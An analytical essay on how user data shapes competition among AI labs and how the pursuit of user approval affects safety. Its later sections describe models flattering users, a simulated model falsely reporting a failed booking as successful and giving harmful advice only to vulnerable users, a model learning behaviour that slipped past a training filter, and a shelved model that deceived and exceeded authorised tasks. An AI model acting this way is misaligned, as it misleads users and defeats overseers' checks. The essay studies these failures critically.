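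A smaller company can sometimes learn from a leader's users without getting the leader's raw data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a small Chinese search engine that used the market leader's search suggestions to improve its own. Those suggestions already contained some of what the leader had learned from its users. The researchers randomly removed this access for some of the smaller engine's more than 2.3 million users. According to Klein and colleagues, the removal cut the rate at which people clicked on suggestions by 4.6%. Similarly, Cliqz's browser software recorded anonymised data on what people searched for and clicked on while using Google.

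Better results may not win many customers, though. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it, which suggests that many had underestimated it. Using Microsoft's search data, the researchers also predicted that market shares would change only slightly if Google shared its click and query data with Microsoft.

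The two findings are compatible. Bing was already much larger than Cliqz, and Klein and colleagues' raters judged its search results better than Cliqz's and worse than Google's. Data helps most when a company has very little of it. Once a rival is nearly as good, habits, defaults and people's beliefs about quality matter more than data.

### What carries over to AI models

A language model depends less than a search engine on other people having asked the same question. When a query is new, a search engine has no clicks on it to learn from, but a language model can often answer by combining what it learned from books, code and other conversations. Clicks are also easier to learn from than chats, because a searcher picks from a list of ten results, while a chatbot user usually sees one answer and may thank the model even if it is wrong.

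The lesson about rare cases applies better to chatbots, since a lab with few users may see too few unusual requests to discover what goes wrong. The parallel is closest when a chatbot searches the web before answering, because it then needs to choose good pages for unusual queries. Google has an advantage there from years of searches rather than from chats with Gemini.

### The AI market in 2025 and 2026

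Having the most users does not guarantee the best models. OpenAI's image feature brought it a surge of users in March 2025, but Google caught up by the end of the year, and Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. All three labs have remained near the frontier since then.

Google is an awkward test of the theory because it had both a viral feature, Nano Banana, and other advantages. It could put Gemini in front of people who already used Search, Android phones and its office software, and it had its own chips and one of the largest AI research groups in the world. Nano Banana, an image editor that became popular in August, is unlikely to explain much of the strength of Gemini 3, the general model Google released that November, because there was little time to collect data, train and test.

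Anthropic is a better test, since it has had far fewer consumer users and no comparable image or video product. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the direction matches other reports.

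Anthropic's success doesn't show that user data is worthless, since programmers give unusually clear feedback and the company wanted consumers' chats enough to change its default. But much of its growth came from business customers whose data is exempt from training, so their money may have helped its models more than their data did, by paying for compute. A lab doesn't need the largest audience to reach the frontier, and a small group of demanding customers may be worth more to it than a much larger group of casual ones.

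Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and said in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month. It also had a great deal of experience in learning from users, as the work on its character chatbots shows. Neither advantage kept its general models at the frontier, and the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed many developers.

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now come from Chinese labs and trail the leading models by some months. These labs' chatbots have much smaller audiences outside China than ChatGPT. DeepSeek's app went viral in January 2025, but only after the company released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. In that case the better model attracted the users, so a correlation between audience size and model quality may not mean that more users lead to better models.

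Rivals probably catch up quickly in part by imitating the leaders. A lab can ask a competitor's model many questions and train on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. ChatGPT's users were sending that many messages every nine or ten minutes in mid-2025. If such a small amount of data can transfer useful abilities, a lab that improves its model with user data will have trouble keeping the whole improvement to itself, because rivals can benefit from the model's outputs without seeing the logs, as with the Chinese search engine.

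Imitation is also limited, because a lab that copies the leading model's answers learns what that model could do at the time but not how its own customers react to its product. Cursor got Composer's general ability from one of Moonshot's models and used data from its own customers for what was hard to copy.

These comparisons involve only a few companies, which differ in money, chips, staff and strategy as well as in users. OpenAI might have fallen further behind without ChatGPT's data, but nobody outside the company can test that. Still, rivals with fewer users have caught up too often for it to be true that more users keep the leader ahead. The evidence fits a modest advantage from having more users, which better research, distribution or a more useful group of customers can outweigh.

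Competitors have found ChatGPT's audience harder to overtake than its models. The audience kept growing through 2026, even as competitors matched OpenAI's technology. Habit and name recognition may explain much of this, as they seem to with Google Search. Learning about individual users may become more important as chatbots remember more about them and personal agents gain access to their email and calendars.

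### How competition authorities see it

Regulators have worried about feedback loops in AI without treating them as proven. In its first review of the AI market in 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned that early developers might use economies of scale and feedback effects to gain an entrenched advantage. In July 2024 it joined the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the FTC in a statement warning that a few companies might control the key inputs to AI, including specialised chips, computing power, data and expertise.

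Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is that user data will entrench the leading labs. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, uses the example of Google Search to argue that feedback loops raise barriers to entry, and that power now comes less from owning a large dataset than from controlling how new data is created and who can get it. A company that runs a popular agent has this sort of control. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that access to data is not currently a barrier in generative AI because developers can get training data free or buy it. That is a good answer for books, code and images, but there is no market for fresh reactions to a company's own latest model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found fierce competition among the leading developers and gave computing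 power and talent as much attention as data.

Companies can also get users' data by buying other companies. The published version of *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) examines acquisitions that remove a rival and give the buyer its data. SpaceXAI's purchase of Cursor raises some of the same issues, although it could increase competition in coding if it helps Grok catch up.

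### The Google search case

A US court has already ordered one company, Google, to share user data. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people interact with its results. He also barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, its voice assistant or the Gemini app, but didn't make it sell Chrome.

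Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to reverse the finding and argues that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

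They are also still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses the government of seeking measures that go beyond what the judge intended. Critics on the other side think the judge did too little. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that this judge and the one in a separate case about advertising technology both found that Google broke the law, then left it with its competitive weapons. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

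The order covers search data but not conversations with Gemini. It could still help AI labs that qualify, because their chatbots need good web results. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has similarly required the largest search engines to give rivals who ask access to data on users' queries.

### Should labs have to share users' chats?

The best economic argument for sharing data is that using it doesn't use it up. If Anthropic learned from a copy of ChatGPT's logs, OpenAI would keep the originals and lose only its exclusive access. Klein and colleagues argue on this basis that forced sharing in search would cost Google little and give smaller companies a reason to innovate. Without sharing, investors may expect a dominant company to copy a smaller company's good ideas and improve them faster with its own data, and so never fund the smaller company. Klein and colleagues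 don't expect sharing to be enough on its own, because Google has other advantages too.

Hagiu and Wright show how data sharing could backfire. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to win customers now by charging low prices, so the leader faces less pressure and can charge more. In their model, this hurts consumers overall when the entrant's basic product is good enough to compete hard without sharing, but not good enough to win before the data arrives. If the entrant is much weaker, it puts little pressure on the leader anyway, and sharing helps consumers. A rule that made all frontier labs share their chats might similarly reduce the free offers they use to attract users, and would give them less reason to build products that produce good data.

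Privacy is a bigger obstacle to sharing chats between labs. Someone who allows OpenAI to train on a chat about a divorce hasn't agreed to send it to five other companies, and each extra copy gives hackers another target. Removing names isn't enough to protect users' privacy. In 2006 AOL released search records that identified users only by number, and reporters soon tracked down one user from her searches. Chats usually reveal much more about a person than searches do.

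The privacy problem is also worst for the most valuable data. Sharing common requests would be fairly safe, but competitors would learn little new from them. In search, small companies lacked the rare queries, and a rare request is more likely to identify the person who made it. A regulator could require labs to share only requests that many people had made, but that would remove most of the benefit of sharing.

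The case for forcing labs to share chats is currently weak because smaller labs have caught up so quickly. It would become stronger if well-funded rivals with good models kept failing because they lacked a particular kind of user data. Even then, a regulator could start with safer measures, such as having labs report which kinds of requests their models handle badly, or letting approved researchers study the logs without copying them.

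Data portability is a more promising remedy for the advantage a company gains by learning about an individual user. European law already gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company and take it elsewhere, and ChatGPT lets users download their chat history. A new assistant could use that history to obtain in minutes what the old one had gathered about the user over a year. This makes switching easier without sending anyone's chats to a company they didn't choose, though it also transfers whatever users have written about other people.

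A download of old chats won't always be enough, because much of what makes an agent useful may be in the profile it has built, its connections to other apps and its record of which suggestions the user accepted. A good portability rule would cover these too, in a format that other companies' agents can read. It wouldn't share what a lab has learned across all its users, but rivals have so far been able to overcome that kind of advantage.

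## What does the pursuit of users and their approval do to safety?

A lab's pursuit of users can make its products less safe. If the lab trains a model on users' approval, the model may learn to flatter or mislead people because they reward it for doing so. Competing for users may also lead the lab to release something it would otherwise have held back, tested for longer or restricted, even if the model itself doesn't change.

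Harmful product launches and flattery by models need different remedies. A better training reward wouldn't stop a company from launching a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers, and testing a model for longer won't reduce flattery if the company counts flattery as success.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

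OpenAI traces the fault to how it combined rewards. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a score that combines several weighted signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

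Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user announces a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.64 to 0.56. If a second change shifts another fifth of the weight in the same direction, the gushing reply wins by 0.62 to 0.58. Either change would have looked harmless if tested separately, because the frank reply would still have won.

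OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who liked the new model. Some expert testers, who chat with each version before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

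The A/B test measured approval, so it was badly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval. Meta was luckier with version 12 of its character model, which had overfitted to its reward model. Users found that version less engaging, so Meta's A/B test showed a loss.

OpenAI saw the problem in early use over the weekend. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, then restored the previous version over about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quotes Altman calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accusing OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement". OpenAI's own account supports a slightly narrower charge, that it trained the model partly on user approval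 and then based its launch decision on approval.

That account is OpenAI's early assessment, and it didn't include results from an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The signal may therefore deserve less blame than it usually gets. But OpenAI named user feedback as a likely cause even though it had reason to understate the fault.

### "Better use of user signals"

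Some OpenAI staff had warned earlier that overusing signals from users could make the model unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Low posted. Engineers kept relying on the signals because GPT-4o had done so well with the public.

In 2025, families of people who had killed themselves or become delusional while using ChatGPT began suing OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. That October, the company said that hundreds of thousands of users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users would have had such symptoms anyway, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. Some doctors think chatbots can trigger or worsen such episodes, while OpenAI and others say the evidence isn't yet clear.

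In December, as Google gained ground, Altman declared a "code red". In the memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and more personalisation, which lets the model draw on a user's earlier chats. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if it makes the model more sycophantic. The published quotations don't fully support that reading. OpenAI said it had already limited the influence of user feedback, and a spokeswoman said it balanced that feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

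A company can make better use of a signal while limiting its weight, so the memo and the statement are compatible. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did this, because it hasn't published how much weight it gives the signal. Altman's goal of topping LM Arena is some reason for concern, since a model can climb that ranking by being likeable.

Users can also push a company back towards flattery after it has tried to reduce it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Users complained about its colder tone, and one wrote that the upgrade had killed off a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

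### Why people reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was common well beyond GPT-4o. Across 11 models from several companies, AI affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

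The researchers then measured the effect on 2,405 Americans. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got an approving chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Across the experiments, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

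A lab that looked only at users' ratings or intentions to return would therefore prefer the chatbot that made people less willing to mend a quarrel. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but neither the label nor the warmth of the reply's tone significantly changed how much it swayed them.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. There was no neutral version. People may dislike an assistant that always disapproves without needing one that always agrees, so a tactful model that sometimes disagreed might have done better. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did.

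### What a model learns when approval is the goal

Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had reported a simulation of this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

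In another task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. This is the same problem as with Kongsilp's thankful customers, except that here the model learned to exploit what the users couldn't see.

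The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from details of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. This would be hard to see in an average approval rate. If approval among that 2% rose from 40% to 90% and everyone else's stayed the same, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, and an A/B test would show a small improvement.

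Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

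The users in these experiments were language models, some of them designed to reward bad advice. A few months later, OpenAI's update showed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users could push a widely used model in the same direction, though the result was much milder. One likely reason is that OpenAI used these ratings as one signal among many, while the simulated users' approval was the whole reward in the basic experiment.

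*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models that compete for an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows the results for that version, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

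| Task and fault | Model | Win rate after training | Fault before | Fault after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
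| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48. With the other model, disinformation fell while posts became more popular. In their summary, El and Zou also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

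El and Zou measured five faults in each of two models, and nine of the ten measurements rose after training, even though the models were told to remain truthful. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Competition for an audience seems to reduce honesty fairly consistently, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the task.

### xAI's image tools

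The clearest case of harm from a release is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. People could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that X added an "edit image" button in late December 2025. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted.

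*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Musk shared an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

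Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women, about 140 a minute for nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period, and put the total at just over three million.

The group also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lowest figure would be abuse on an enormous scale. The group didn't look at users' requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total for all sexualised images doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures.

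X first responded on 8 or 9 January by limiting Grok's image tools on the network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images but also made the tools a benefit of subscribing. About five days later it blocked requests to the Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still produced sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit deepfakes were still on the platform.

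The case that xAI accepted these risks to grow rests mainly on accounts from former and current employees. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk pressed staff in meeting after meeting to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent with Grok. According to heise online's *Media report*, which summarises the investigation, X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities, and xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while competitors had several dozen.

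These insiders are anonymous, and their accounts don't show that anyone decided to allow images of undressed children because they would attract users. Musk said he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok, and X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. Negligence is enough to explain the evidence, but growth goals probably contributed to that negligence, since the company had received specific warnings, had very few people to act on them, and measured success in seconds of use.

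The push for users seems to have worked, at least for a while. Grok had risen to sixth among free apps in Apple's US store when The Independent covered the investigation, although the publicity may have helped.

A lab that attracts users by dropping a restriction will also collect a lot of data about what people do without that restriction, which may be of little use for anything else. The Washington Post reports that staff training Grok for sexual conversations suddenly had to listen to users' sexual conversations with it, including some held in Tesla cars. Herald Business describes Grok's heavy reliance on adult content and reports that even its coding model received many sexual requests because it was cheaper.

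### Growth and testing at other companies

Evidence that competition has shortened testing elsewhere is weaker. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, rather than the months they once had. These reports concern tests for dangers such as help with weapons, and they attribute the shorter testing to competition between labs in general more than to any particular consumer feature.

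In December 2025, OpenAI executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, according to Low. It isn't clear that the employees were concerned about safety. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that the code red was largely about speeding up improvement in certain areas, Fortune (2025) reports. This is consistent with a company in a hurry, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped a safety test.

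### How wide use can make models safer

The best counterargument is that a lab can't find every failure before release. OpenAI argues that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice, and its own update supports this. The company missed the sycophancy during months of preparation, but the problem became clear within two days of public use. OpenAI also says it only then fully recognised how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

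Usage data has also helped to correct a problem. In the month OpenAI published its estimate of users in distress, it also reported a 65% reduction in ChatGPT replies that fell short of its rules for mental health conversations. OpenAI wrote those rules and measured the reduction itself. Still, a lab that never looked at such conversations would have struggled to learn how common they were or what its model was doing wrong.

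Data from real use also helps labs detect misuse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise harmful text. OpenAI searched real traffic for messages likely to contain rare kinds of harm and had people label them, because a random sample would have contained very few. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that groups conversations with Claude by topic while protecting users' privacy. The tool helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, which was hard to spot from any single conversation.

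The rarer a harm is, the more users a lab needs to find it this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the lab needs about 30,000 users if the harm affects one user in 10,000, and about 3 million if it affects one in a million. A lab can find the rarest harms this way only if its service is very popular and it has some means of noticing them.

Both main failures were common. OpenAI could have detected the flattery in a small trial if it had measured it, and its testers had already partly noticed it. One person could have discovered in minutes that Grok would edit a photo of a stranger to show them in a bikini. The argument for learning from wide use is good for unexpected and unusual harms, but it doesn't justify releasing a product with a common fault that the company's own staff had warned about.

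### Which penalties come before a release?

Companies respond quickly to bad publicity. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and X restricted Grok's image tools within about two weeks. But publicity hurts a company only after people have seen the harm, and it may have little effect when the harmful feature attracts users.

Lawsuits are slower. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, almost 18 months after the sycophantic update, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with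 the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the claims are true.

Grok's victims have also gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over explicit deepfakes of herself, PBS reported. In July the British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in the chatbot, which had made sexualised pictures of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making ...*). If Asato wins, xAI could have to change Grok itself, which an award of damages would not necessarily require.

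Regulators have moved slowly too. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before it can make a final one. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had still not made a final decision nearly 11 months after the nine days in which Grok made the images.

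A company may launch a feature even after taking into account the fine it could face. British law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. If a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of paying the maximum, its expected loss is 2% of a year's revenue, so a feature expected to bring in more profit than that could still seem worthwhile. A delayed fine is even less of a deterrent, especially to a company that thinks it is in a race that will soon be over.

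British and European law both require large platforms to assess the risks of major changes before launching them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports under the European law and found no mention of Grok, although it was built into the network. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, when a new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators haven't vigorously enforced the old ones.

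The most encouraging example of restraint before a release is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes safety chief Saachi Jain as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

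OpenAI gave up a launch in a close race, which suggests that competition doesn't always override safety. The lawsuits and embarrassment of 2025 may have made the company more careful, though outsiders can't tell how much. Caution also served its commercial interests this time, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A model that flatters people is a harder test of restraint, since many customers like being flattered.

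### Remedies

After the April update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is sensible, because someone who enjoys being told to quit their job may feel differently three months later. But the result depends on how the lab measures satisfaction. Counting the users who return may reward flattery even more strongly, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were keener to return to the approving chatbot, and GPT-4o's admirers fought to keep that model. It would be better to ask people weeks later whether the advice had turned out well, but such surveys are slow, many people won't answer them, and none of the experiments here has tested training on them.

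There is more evidence for limiting the weight of user signals. When Meta trained its assistant to earn love reactions, a larger weight on them damaged helpfulness much more than a smaller one. A low cap should therefore help, but even the smaller weight did some damage. In the restaurant example, the frank reply wins as long as thumbs ratings have less than a third of the weight. A real lab has to find its threshold by experiment, and the threshold will differ between topics. Williams and colleagues' results with the 2% also suggest that a lab should check separately how a cap works for the users most likely to reward bad advice, because one that works on average may fail for them.

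A lab can also keep reactions out of the reward and use them only to help choose training examples, as Meta did with its character models. The lab still gets some of the information in the reactions, and the model has less opportunity to exploit them.

Expert review would probably have delayed the April update if OpenAI had given its testers a veto. The company has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it meant this. Review works best when the model hasn't trained against the reviewers' judgements. Williams and colleagues used their filter during training, and their model learned behaviour that got past it. A lab that keeps adjusting a model until the same few experts approve may similarly end up training it to please them.

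Cheng and colleagues want regulators to be able to require behavioural audits before release, including a measure of how often a model endorses what users have done. Their own tests of 11 commercial and open models show that researchers outside the companies can measure this. An audit would need to include conversations with vulnerable users, because standard tests of flattery and toxicity often failed to distinguish Williams and colleagues' manipulative models from the originals.

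A rule could also require labs to disclose which engagement measures their managers watch, whether staff bonuses depend on them, and how much weight user reactions have in training. The public learned about xAI's "user active seconds" and OpenAI's dashboards of daily users only from insiders. There is little direct evidence that disclosure would change what companies do. X's risk reports show how easily a company can leave out the product that matters most, so the rule would have to specify the products and measures it covers. Knowing that they were reading an AI's reply did not protect people from flattery, so a warning label is unlikely to protect them either. The disclosures should therefore go to regulators and independent researchers as well as users.
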